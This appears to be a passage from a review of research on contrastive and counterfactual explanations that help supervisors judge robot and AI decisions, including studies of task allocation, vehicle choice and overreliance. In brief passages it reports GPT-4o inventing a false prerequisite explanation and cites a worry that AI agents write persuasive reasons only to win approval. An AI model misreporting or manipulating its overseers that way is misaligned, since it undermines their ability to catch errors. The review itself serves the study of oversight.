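1. The supervisor asks one or more questions of the form "Why is this robot not assigned to that task?" Together, the questions define a different task allocation, the foil.
2. The planner works out a schedule and a motion plan for the foil.
3. If the foil is impossible, the program gives the cause. A robot may lack something that the task requires, the tasks may be in the wrong order, or there may be no route.
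4. If the foil is possible, the program compares who does each task in the two plans. It also compares how long the whole job, each task and each robot's share of the work take.
5. It drops time differences of less than about 10 percent and puts everything else into ready-made sentences.

Step 2 saves the supervisor a lot of work. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested how well people understood recommendations for groups. Questions about counterfactuals took almost two minutes each, compared with less than 40 seconds for questions about whether a recommendation was correct.

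All three parts of the plan contribute to the explanation. The task allocation determines which robots' abilities the explanation lists, the schedule supplies the times, and the speeds used for the motion plan can explain why one robot takes longer than another.

In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor suggests sending the dump truck instead of the ambulance to clear some debris. The explanation lists what both vehicles can do and states that the whole job would take 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55. It gives the dump truck's speed as 4 metres per second and the ambulance's as 40, when the ambulance's true speed is 8. Hardly anyone would believe that a vehicle at a disaster site travels at 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour. The explanation supports using the ambulance, but this implausible speed also gives the supervisor a good reason to distrust the plan.

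The wording could be better. Equipment appears as a row of numbers, such as [2500, 1, 0], and the percentages are misleading. The explanation describes the change from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes as 32 percent more time, but it is 39 percent. Dividing the difference by the average of the two times gives roughly the published figure. If the program calculates all its percentages this way, its "154% more time" for clearing the debris means nearly eight times as long.

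### Correcting six rescue plans

Schneider and colleagues tested the explanations in person with 22 people at a US university. (The paper's breakdown by gender adds up to 27, so at least one of its numbers is wrong.) Each participant reviewed six plans that divided seven tasks, such as rescuing people and defusing a bomb, among four robots (a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance). Two plans came from a correct specification, and the other four came from specifications in which the researchers had put five errors each. Of the 20 errors, eight were about the robots' abilities, ten about the tasks' requirements and two about the robots' speeds.

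Participants first judged whether a plan was correct without seeing any explanation. If they suspected a mistake, they could pose foils, read the explanations and correct the specification. They stopped when they believed everything was correct, or when they thought errors remained but did not know how to fix them.

Half the participants received CE-MRS explanations, and the other half received tables from an earlier method called CMAoE. The tables showed how much longer the foil would take and which robots would gain or lose tasks, but not the robots' abilities or speeds.

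| Measure | Tables (11 people) | CE-MRS (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the original plan | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| Errors corrected | 29.5% | 62.7% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 5.24 | 1.33 |
| Faulty specifications fully corrected | 0% | 25% |
| Correct judgements of the final plan | 22.7% | 18.2% |

People with CE-MRS corrected more than twice as many errors. Even with such small groups, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the published standard deviations describe differences between people, a Welch test gives a t of about 4.4. The improvement was significant for errors in abilities and requirements but not in speeds, although two speed errors per person is very little data.

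People were much worse at judging whether a plan was correct. Someone who called every original plan faulty would have been right 67 percent of the time, and neither group did much better than that. Schneider and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which is not enough to calculate d-prime.

Participants' judgements of the final plans are more worrying. If these scores cover the four faulty specifications, someone who always answered that errors remained would have scored 100 percent with the tables and 75 percent with CE-MRS. Participants apparently approved many plans that still contained errors. The low scores don't mean that the explanations made people worse at judging plans, because people were judging versions they had already worked on. Correcting three of five errors may have made them overconfident. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of explanation helped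 people assess whether a plan was correct, and that neither was designed to.

The experiment also can't show that contrast helps, because both groups compared the plan with a foil. CE-MRS added information from the specification, and a plain list of the robots' abilities and speeds might have worked just as well. The researchers made participants change each value separately to discourage them from re-entering the whole specification, which suggests that participants could look up or remember the correct values. A real supervisor who had those values would probably do best to check everything.

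*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who contest automated decisions. In its example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing Aisha her record and asking whether it is right would be easier and more reliable. For a large team of robots, though, checking every value could take a long time, and a foil at least narrows the search to the values that matter for one choice.

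### Explaining an unwelcome result

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023) designed CMAoE, the method behind the tables, for different readers, namely members of a group who are unhappy with what a central system has decided for them. In an example from their paper, *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, Alice asks why the shared depot has no room for her bed. Like Krarup and colleagues' program, CMAoE re-plans with her request as a constraint, and in the new solution her bed replaces Bob's. Alice values her bed at 2 and Bob values his at 4, so the group's total value would fall by 2.

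The program scores each possible foil by a formula:

α × quality − β × number of changes

A large α produces the best solution that includes Alice's bed, even if many other things have to move. A large β keeps most of the original solution, which makes the explanation shorter but can make Alice's idea look worse than it is. A large α is therefore fairer to the alternative a supervisor asks about, though the two settings often gave similar results in the researchers' tests.

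Zehtabi and colleagues tested the explanations on 207 computer science students, using four kinds of problem. They gave participants bad outcomes so that they would have something to complain about. Each participant then saw one of three messages: "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", the total loss from giving them what they wanted, or a full list of who would gain and lose.

In the task allocation problem, the average desire to complain was initially 3.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 4.00 among people who then saw the apology, 2.67 among those who saw the total loss and 2.89 among those who saw the full list. The total loss, a single number, worked at least as well as the list here, although the list had lower averages in the other three problems.

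In a second study with 40 people, Zehtabi and colleagues compared their full lists with counterfactual explanations, which showed people what different preferences would have produced the result they wanted. In the depot problem, the desire to complain fell from 4.42 to 3.05 with the lists and to 3.81 with the counterfactuals. In a problem about seating wedding guests, it was nearly the same after both, at 2.59 and 2.60.

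These results show that comparisons can make people accept an outcome that is bad for them, but not that people accept it for good reasons. Every solution was optimal by the system's own measure, so if a complaint counts as an override, every override in these studies would have been a false alarm. The effect of the single number is a little troubling because the number gives people almost nothing to check.

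### An allocator that can refute every objection

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2024), in *‘Why Didn’t You Allocate This Task to Them?’*, went further and designed a system that can always explain why its allocation is better than the alternative someone proposes. The system, AITA, divides tasks among people. They know how much effort or time each task would cost them but have only a rough idea of the costs to others. The paper's 2020 version describes how AITA uses a simulated negotiation:

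1. Starting with AITA, each party in turn proposes a complete task allocation, and the others accept or reject it. After a rejection, the next party proposes whichever remaining allocation costs it least.
2. The program works backwards from the last possible proposal to find out what everyone would accept, assuming that people reject an allocation if they can expect a cheaper one later.
3. AITA announces the resulting allocation. It is fair in the sense that nobody could get a cheaper one that the others would accept.
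4. If someone objects and proposes an alternative, the program starts a new negotiation from that proposal. The explanation shows how the others would respond, and how the negotiation would end with an allocation at least as costly for the objector as the original.

For example, AITA divides five projects between two employees and gives one of them projects 2 and 5. This employee wants to give project 2 to the other employee. AITA refutes the idea with a three-step negotiation.

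A refutation provably always exists, because if the objector could get a lower-cost allocation that everyone else would accept, the original negotiation would have produced it. This assumes that AITA has everyone's true costs. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that an objection could also start a conversation about costs that nobody had disclosed to the system, but they leave this for future work.

In the experiments, 38 students considered how to divide work in a restaurant kitchen and in a class project, and 40 graduate students considered how to divide the writing of a paper. They chose between AITA's allocation and two or three alternatives, each with one task moved to another person. Most chose AITA's allocation as fair.

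In the kitchen and class project scenarios, those who preferred an alternative then rated three explanations from 1 to 5. One asserted that the others would reject the alternative and that it might hurt the team's performance. Another listed everyone's costs and the team's performance for every possible allocation. The third showed the negotiation.

| Explanation | Kitchen: easy to understand | Kitchen: convincing | Class project: easy to understand | Class project: convincing |
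|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

People wanted more than an assertion. In the class project, they found the negotiation more convincing than the full list of costs, although it was harder to understand. In the paper-writing scenario, people saw only the negotiation and found it understandable but only moderately convincing. The ratings come from very few people. All the averages for the kitchen could come from just six raters, and those for the class project from five.

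Zahedi and colleagues measured whether people considered an allocation fair and whether an explanation convinced them. They did not ask participants to find a wrong cost or a bad allocation. The full list would help most with finding such errors, because it contains every cost that could be wrong, but it was no more convincing than the negotiation.

### When the person objecting is right

AITA's guarantee covers only the recorded costs. In the two-robot example, a system with the same guarantee would refute the supervisor's correct objection because it would use the recorded nine minutes for B. The refutation could still help if it showed the nine minutes and the supervisor knew about the new gripper. But AITA's explanations reveal as little as possible about other people's costs, and people usually know their own costs best. If the system has the wrong cost for Bob, Alice may see it in her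 explanation without realising that it is wrong. Bob would recognise the error at once, but the explanation goes to Alice because she asked for it.

Convincing people is a reasonable aim when the system has better information than they do. In simulations by Zahedi and colleagues, people who underestimated their colleagues' costs often wrongly thought they had found a better allocation. A true and persuasive answer would prevent an argument in such a team. A supervisor's objection should be treated differently because the supervisor may know something the system does not.

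Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies reviewing a decision from evidence that justifies overturning it. A supervisor who finds B's nine minutes implausible may not know enough to override the allocation but has good reason to ask someone to check the robot. Huang and Grote also recommend letting people ask several questions they choose themselves, so that the decision-maker can't pick the most convenient explanation. CE-MRS already lets supervisors try one foil after another.

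A shorter explanation can make a decision harder to check. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) explains decisions that minimise the total cost to several agents. In its example, the chosen option costs 1 + 1 = 2 and the alternative costs 2 + 3 = 5. The shortest explanation leaves out the alternative's cost of 2, because the 3 alone is already more than the chosen option's total. Suppose the supervisor knows that the 3 should be a 1. The alternative then seems to cost only 1, so the supervisor overrides the decision. But the alternative actually costs 2 + 1 = 3, so the original decision was right. After correcting a number, the supervisor therefore needs the program to recalculate both options.

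Rachmut and colleagues found that people prefer short explanations. In a study that recruited 130 people, 64 percent of one group found two reasons easier to understand than three, and 81 percent of the other group found two easier than four. The study did not test whether people could tell a good decision from a bad one.

As with Krarup and colleagues' constrained plans, some alternatives are better than the system's choice even by the system's own measure of cost. Rachmut and colleagues define a valid explanation as one in which the alternative costs at least as much as the chosen solution. They tested meeting schedules that no single change could improve, and asked about the best alternatives that changed three to nine meetings at once. In 14 to 22 percent of cases, the alternative had a lower cost, so no valid explanation existed. The program counts this as a failure to explain, but it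 is the most useful result a supervisor could get, and the screen should show it as "Your alternative is better."

A program can also show that a user's alternative is as good as the recommended plan. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, explain timetables by searching for the smallest set of constraints that prevents the alternative from being as good as the plan. If the search finds no such set, the program reports that the two are equally good. In one example, a user asks why a programming course is not in the third semester, and the program correctly finds that it would fit there just as well. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024 that was given only the plan and the data, generated the false explanation that the change would break the rules on prerequisites. A supervisor could easily have believed this and dropped a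 good idea.

*OptiChat* (2025) also combines a language model with calculations. Its developers tested it on 172 questions, including some about why a solution didn't include an alternative. They measured whether its answers were correct, which is necessary for good supervision, but not what people did with them.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) asked 21 people to predict what a team of search-and-rescue robots would do. When a user asks why two robots don't complete a task, their program gives the missing condition, for example that another task may have to come first. People answered significantly more prediction questions correctly with these explanations than with explanations that covered each robot separately and left out uncertain conditions. But they did not have to judge whether the robots were dividing the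 work well.

An experiment in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) comes closer to supervision. Participants judged whether a robot's route through a building was valid and optimal, and could ask for details missing from their map. The reward scheme discouraged wrong answers, and most people judged the routes correctly. Researchers studying contested task allocations could use the same kind of test, plant errors in some of the costs, and count how often an explanation persuades people to withdraw a correct objection.

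## Whether contrast helps people reject wrong decisions

Researchers who study automated advice often plant errors on purpose. A program recommends something, the researchers make it wrong in a known share of cases, and they record whether people accept it. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of right recommendations that people accept, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that they reject. For a supervisor, a correct rejection means overriding a wrong decision, which counted as a hit earlier. (Many of these papers call a correct acceptance a hit instead.)

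Views differ on how showing an alternative affects these rates. One view is that the contrast gives people something to check. If the robot states that it would have taken the stairs at 90 percent, the supervisor knows which number to compare with the camera feed. The opposing view is that any fluent reason persuades people, whether or not the decision is right. The explanation might also make people warier, or they might ignore it.

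| If explanations mainly... | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| give people something to check | More | More |
| persuade people | More | Fewer |
| make people warier | Fewer | More |
| go unread | No change | No change |

Higher overall accuracy doesn't show that people are checking recommendations better, because they may only have been persuaded to accept more of them. Suppose a program is right 75 percent of the time, and a persuasive explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by ten percentage points. In 100 decisions, people will accept 7.5 more right recommendations and 2.5 more wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by five percentage points even though they catch fewer mistakes.

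### Choosing between two vehicles

In the experiments closest to robot supervision, people send out uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), a program recommended a main plan and a backup plan for each mission and displayed its reasoning at one of three levels of detail. The main plan was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the program showed more of its reasoning, people performed better and trusted it more, without taking longer. The correct-rejection rate is a coarse measure, though, because with only three wrong plans per level, each person can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent.

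*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment with many more decisions. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions and had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose one of two vehicles. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover it. The importance of each factor varied by mission, and conditions such as rain along the route also mattered. A program recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Plan A was wrong in 25 percent of missions.

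In half of the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the program gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the program rated higher on each factor, with bar graphs of both vehicles' scores and the adjustments behind them. This second display, a plan comparison, also let students see the program's mistakes. If the program had left out the rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so students couldn't simply reject every plan in which they spotted an error.

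With the comparison, students accepted more right recommendations but did not reject more wrong ones. Their d-prime rose, their criterion shifted towards accepting, and they decided faster. It may seem odd that discrimination improved when people caught no more mistakes. These invented figures show how it can happen:

| | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 75) | 60 | 66 |
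| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| d-prime | 1.09 | 1.43 |
| c (higher means more reluctant to override) | 0.29 | 0.46 |

People in this example became better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but the improvement only reduced needless overrides. If c had stayed at 0.29, the higher d-prime would have let them catch about 17 of the 25 mistakes, but they would have made about three more needless overrides.

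Whether they are now too reluctant again depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally serious, these people still override too readily (the best c is about 0.77). If missing a wrong recommendation is five times as serious, which is probably more realistic for a rescue robot, they are far too reluctant (the best c is about −0.36).

The result fits neither account well, because checking should have increased correct rejections and persuasion should have reduced them. Both effects may have occurred and cancelled out, or students may have used the comparison to confirm good plans quickly without checking the graphs against the map.

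Other experiments with similar tasks suggest that the effect depends on whether people expect mistakes. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people learned before each block of missions how reliable the program would be. When it was less reliable, showing more of its reasoning helped them reject wrong advice. When it was highly reliable, they still accepted wrong advice too often. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people who saw more reasoning rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling right advice from wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

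When a robot is wrong only once in fifty decisions, its supervisor has little reason to compare its decisions with the alternatives, and that is also when a wrong decision is easiest to miss.

Telling people when to be careful only partly solves this. About half of the 131 students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 percent. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, and their ability to tell the two apart (d-prime) did not change significantly. The label also did not make the plan comparison any more useful.

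In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people decide when to see the comparison, reasoning that they would study it more closely if they had asked for it. Across two experiments, people chose to see it in 41 percent of missions, mostly those they found difficult. Neither choosing when to see the comparison nor always seeing it made people more accurate, although always seeing it made their decisions faster. The first experiment, in which the program was wrong 20 percent of the time, had 73 participants, which should have been enough to detect an effect as large as in the group's earlier studies. When the group pooled all its experiments with this task, showing more reasoning still improved accuracy.

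These experiments don't isolate the effect of contrast. Students always knew that Plan B was the alternative, and the comparison added several kinds of information at once. No group saw the same detail about Plan A alone, so contrast may have contributed nothing beyond the extra facts.

Plan comparisons worked better in the delivery-robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, where they raised both correct acceptances and correct rejections. One likely reason is that the delivery robot's figures were correct and only its priorities were wrong, so people could find the mistake using the figures on the screen. In the vehicle task, some of the figures were wrong, and people had to check them against the map. Comparisons may therefore be better at exposing wrong priorities than factual errors, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

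### Counterfactuals that people like but do not use

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared counterfactual explanations with six other kinds and with no explanation. They recruited 286 people online to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would prefer. A virtual agent, pictured as a robot, suggested an answer to each question. In the main part of the study, five of its 14 suggestions were wrong.

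The counterfactual explanation named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for the agent to give it. The researchers wrote every explanation by hand. Explanations supported even the wrong suggestions, so participants could not identify a wrong suggestion by checking whether its explanation contradicted it.

People rated the counterfactual explanation highest on a questionnaire about how understandable and useful the explanations were, with an average of 177 out of 210. Those who saw no explanation gave a significantly lower average of 158. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people accepted right suggestions, how often they accepted wrong ones, or how many questions they got right.

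With about 36 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between two groups, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. A smaller benefit or harm is still possible. Participants also believed that a different agent was advising them on each question, so unlike a supervisor who works with the same robot every day, they had no chance to learn where one agent tends to go wrong.

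A counterfactual can change how much people rely on a system, but that change doesn't show whether they rely on it wisely. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares counterfactuals that give a single alternative value with ones that give a range. For the search robot, a single-value counterfactual might be that the robot would have taken the stairs at an estimate of 90 percent, and a range might be that it would have done so at any estimate from 90 to 100 percent. Only people who saw ranges relied on the AI significantly more than people who saw no explanation.

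That rise could mean either that people checked the explanation or that it persuaded them. But the effect disappeared when key facts about the case were hidden from them. Hiding those facts should have mattered less if a fluent reason were enough to persuade people, so this slightly favours the view that they were comparing the explanation with the case.

Another approach is to contrast the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built explanations of this kind in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. For example, suppose the AI sends the search robot up the ramp, but most people would choose the stairs because they are faster. An ordinary explanation would only justify the ramp, while a contrastive one would explain why the ramp is better even though the stairs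 are faster.

In an experiment with 628 people, these contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to decide on their own, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Decisions made with the AI were no less accurate. This could help supervisors in the long run, because people who understand a task are better able to notice a bad decision. But deciding well alone is a different skill from rejecting a wrong decision that a machine has just recommended and explained.

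Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians, who are experts in the task, evaluated explanations of AI systems that read medical images. Feature attributions, such as a heat map over a scan, often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions and automation bias was less clear. Several studies linked better results, including on automation bias, to explanations that used similar past cases or recognisable medical concepts. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile, and rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

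The review doesn't settle whether contrast helps, but other studies show a similar pattern. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. Follow-up work by some of the same researchers found that feature attributions had this effect, while examples that people could reason from improved their decisions. With language models, explanations also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people were better at telling them apart when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

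This supports the earlier point that explanations help mainly where people can check them against something else. By that standard, "If the stair estimate had been 90 percent, the robot would have taken the stairs" is useful to a supervisor who can see the stairs. If the supervisor can't see them because the camera is broken, the explanation only makes the robot sound more reasonable.

These results apply only in part to robot supervision. In most of the experiments, people had to enter an answer, so rejecting advice took about as much effort as accepting it, whereas a supervisor accepts the robot's decision by doing nothing. The robot also keeps moving while the supervisor reads, so a late override may be useless. The experimental systems made far more mistakes than a robot in regular use should, which probably kept people alert, and students in the vehicle task learned after each mission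 whether they had been right. Because real supervision is likely to be harder in all these ways, a display that fails to help people catch mistakes in a quiet experiment is unlikely to do better in the van, and one that succeeds still needs testing there.

### Following a robot more than a computer

Support for the persuasion account sometimes comes from an experiment in which people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant. *Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) gave 55 people 30 minutes to work out the plant's rules by trial and error. Eleven worked alone, 22 could ask a computer for advice, and 22 could ask iCub, a humanoid robot that sat beside them. Participants indicated what they planned to do, and could then ask the computer or robot what it would do and why.

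Half of the people with each agent received standard explanations, which cited the factors that mattered most to the agent's decisions. The other half received contrastive explanations, which cited a factor that distinguished the agent's suggestion from what the program expected the person to do. Either kind could be, for example, that the water level in the steam generator was too low. The contrast affected which reason the agent gave, but the agent did not necessarily mention the alternative.

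When participants had asked for a contrastive explanation, those with the robot followed its suggestion 65 percent of the time on average, and those with the computer 47 percent (p = 0.038). Matarese and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations made people more inclined to follow the robot. But the robot and the computer both gave contrastive explanations, so comparing them can't show an effect of contrast. When the researchers compared contrastive with standard explanations from the same robot, they found no differences in behaviour.

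Even the difference between robot and computer is uncertain, because each percentage comes from about 11 people, and the computer group took part in Germany while the robot group took part in Italy. The robot was also an expert at the task, so following it was usually sensible. Without wrong suggestions, the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance.

The people who worked alone did best on the final test of how the plant works, scoring significantly higher than three of the four groups with an agent. They had also damaged the plant more often and tried more actions during training, so they may have learned from their mistakes or from more practice. Buçinca and colleagues found that people can learn more from good contrastive explanations than from one-sided ones, but that experiment compared two kinds of help. People may learn less from either kind than from doing the task without help,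 which would be a reason to let future supervisors drive the robot themselves for a while.

### Showing the case against a decision

Most explainable systems recommend an option and give reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed the more radical change of having them present evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending any, and leave the judgement to the person. This approach, which he called evaluative AI, would still use existing tools, including contrastive explanations. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better in some settings, such as when there are very many decisions to make.

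One way to produce such evidence is to calculate its weight:

weight = ln(probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that the stairs will hold, and the robot sees no cracks. If 80 percent of sound staircases and 40 percent of unsound ones have no visible cracks, the weight of this evidence is ln(0.8/0.4), or +0.69. The robot also measures strong vibrations, which occur on 10 percent of sound staircases and 40 percent of unsound ones, for a weight of −1.39. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up to −0.69. If the odds were even at the start, the chance that the stairs will hold is now one in three.

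A supervisor who knows that an excavator outside is causing the vibrations can disregard them. That leaves only the +0.69, and the chance rises from one in three to two in three. A supervisor shown only the one-in-three figure would not have known that it depended on the vibrations.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a display based on these weights. People who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. Compared with the recommendation, the display slightly increased under-reliance. Since accuracy still rose, it must have prevented more wrong decisions than it caused, which is often worthwhile for a supervisor.

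An experiment with the vehicle task had less favourable results. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the recommendation separately from the information about the two vehicles. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Depending on their group, they saw no extra information, graphs of both vehicles' scores, or graphs that also showed how the system had calculated the scores. The recommendations and the information were sometimes wrong. After each choice, students who saw graphs also judged whether the information in them was accurate.

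Without recommendations, students were better at telling which of the system's information was accurate, apparently because they examined it more closely. We would expect this from Miller's argument. But they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer, and the extra information improved their choices significantly only when they also had a recommendation.

The two results need not conflict. Le and colleagues' display weighed the evidence for each hypothesis, whereas the students without recommendations had to combine three scores of differing importance themselves, which a recommendation would have done for them. Finding a false reading only helps a supervisor if it leads to a better override, so these experiments don't justify removing the robot's recommendation altogether. Removing it would also be hard when the robot acts on its own unless someone intervenes, because its default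 choice is itself a recommendation.

A compromise is to keep the recommendation and add the case against it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests this with counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's advice. Showing them only when people's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task, and made final decisions 8 to 20 percent more accurate. This means people rejected more wrong advice, and the gain in accuracy suggests they didn't simply come to distrust all of the AI's advice.

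Showing counter-explanations all the time worked less well. In one setting, people with high trust who always saw them did worse than those who never saw any, perhaps because they stopped reading them carefully. To show them only when trust is too high, a robot would need to detect signs of excessive trust, such as a long series of approvals without a look at the camera. Inferring the supervisor's state of mind this way will sometimes be wrong.

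Weighing evidence also takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that people may prefer a recommendation because it is easier, and suggests that evaluative AI suits experts who make important decisions and have time to explore the options. A supervisor may be an expert making an important decision, but in the van case the supervisor has only fifteen seconds.

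### Stating what would reverse a decision

In a position paper on human supervision of AI agents, mainly ones that write software, Lumbroso worries that an agent can produce text that sounds like a reason but serves only to win approval. He wants explanations that can fail a test, so he proposes that every consequential decision come with a reversal condition, the condition under which it would have gone the other way. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but Lumbroso wants a written record that someone else can check.

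His test has two steps. Applied to the search robot, it might work like this:

1. A second reader sees only the record, which states that the robot chose the ramp because the stair estimate was 82 percent and would have chosen the stairs at 90. The reader predicts what the robot would do if the estimate were 93, and if the battery charge were slightly lower.
2. Someone runs the robot's program again with each change and compares its choice with the prediction.

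If the robot still takes the ramp at 93 percent, the record may have left out another reason, or the stated one may be false. If the lower battery charge makes it take the stairs, something the record doesn't mention is affecting the decision. The test is hardly needed for a robot with one simple rule. It would be more useful for a robot that has learned its behaviour from data, because an explanation may then describe poorly what the program does.

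Passing the test shows that the record describes how the robot decides, but its premises may still be false, as Lumbroso acknowledges. For example, a robot with dust on its sensor could pass. The test takes too long for a supervisor to run during a rescue, so it belongs in an audit beforehand. During the rescue, the supervisor could then at least assume that the robot's decision really depends on the stated condition, and spend the available seconds judging whether the 82 percent figure is believable.

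Lumbroso illustrates the proposal with examples from his own work but does not test whether it helps people catch mistakes. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that someone would have given whatever the content. This fits the measure used here, because a supervisor who approves everything has a correct-acceptance rate of 100 percent, a correct-rejection rate of zero and no discrimination.

### Experience and responsibility

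Most participants in these experiments were new to the task, and beginners may need different help from experienced supervisors. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

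Novices intervened earlier than the other groups, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced people gave it time to free itself. On average, the robot explored no more of the tunnels after a novice's intervention than it did alone (p = 0.13), while the other two groups improved on the robot's performance. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help.

Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8. The middle group gave only 4.2. These ratings come from the 19 of 27 participants who completed the questions.

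The statistics make the differences look more certain than they are. The analysis seems to have treated each person's four interventions as independent, and some of the p-values for differences between groups are too small to be consistent with the overall test of how much area the robot covered (p = 0.036). With only five experienced people, the general pattern is more credible than the exact size of the differences.

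Jiang and colleagues did not vary the robot's explanations. But if novices already override too early, an explanation that gives them more reasons to doubt the robot could make them override even earlier. They might benefit more from learning how often the robot frees itself. An experienced supervisor may already know that and need only the one fact that makes the current situation unusual. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to notice problems themselves. Relying on the robot to ask is convenient but fails when it doesn't detect its own mistake.

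Supervisors must also feel that the decision is partly theirs. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with all six to choose from and others with four, two or one.

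People who had only one action to choose felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else. They also felt they understood less and had contributed less to the outcome. Having two actions was enough to avoid most of this, since people who had two, four or six did not differ significantly.

The group shown one action also made the most accurate decisions. In the first nine situations, the AI always left a correct action available, so this group succeeded by accepting the one suggestion it saw. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. People in all groups rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, perhaps because doing so would not have saved the drone either.

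The experiment is relevant to how a robot should present an alternative, although it did not test explanations. A supervisor who can only approve the ramp or stop the robot has less choice than one who can also send it up the stairs. But Faas and colleagues warn that designers could add options that do not give people a real choice. A supervisor still has only one realistic option if the screen always compares the robot's plan with something nobody would choose, such as the slower speed that one mariner considered useless.

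## Time, attention and the choice of alternative

Supervisors have to read about an alternative before it can help them. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, the counterfactual explanation for the van takes four and a half of the supervisor's fifteen seconds. The plan comparison takes nearly seven, and the supervisor still has to look at the camera feed. But a well-chosen foil can shorten an explanation, because the program can leave out anything irrelevant to the comparison.

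### An extra sentence in an entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a humanoid robot in the entrance hall of a university building for 32 hours over four days. The robot tried to start conversations with passers-by. It estimated how engaged each person it detected was, based on their distance and whether they were looking at the robot. It then multiplied this estimate by its confidence in the detection to give each person a score. The robot waved at the person with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. Otherwise it greeted nobody in particular.

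People who walked up to the robot's tablet could take a one-question test. They saw a photo of the robot's most recent decision and one of three texts. The first only stated the decision, for example that the robot had tried to get Person A to talk to it. The second added a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. The third also included a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had been looking away. Participants then imagined that someone called Bob was also there, and chose what the robot would do from three answers or "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0.

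| Text | People | Average score (standard deviation) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 (0.94) | about 14 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 (0.89) | about 16 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 (0.91) | about 13 |

The numbers of right answers are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations.

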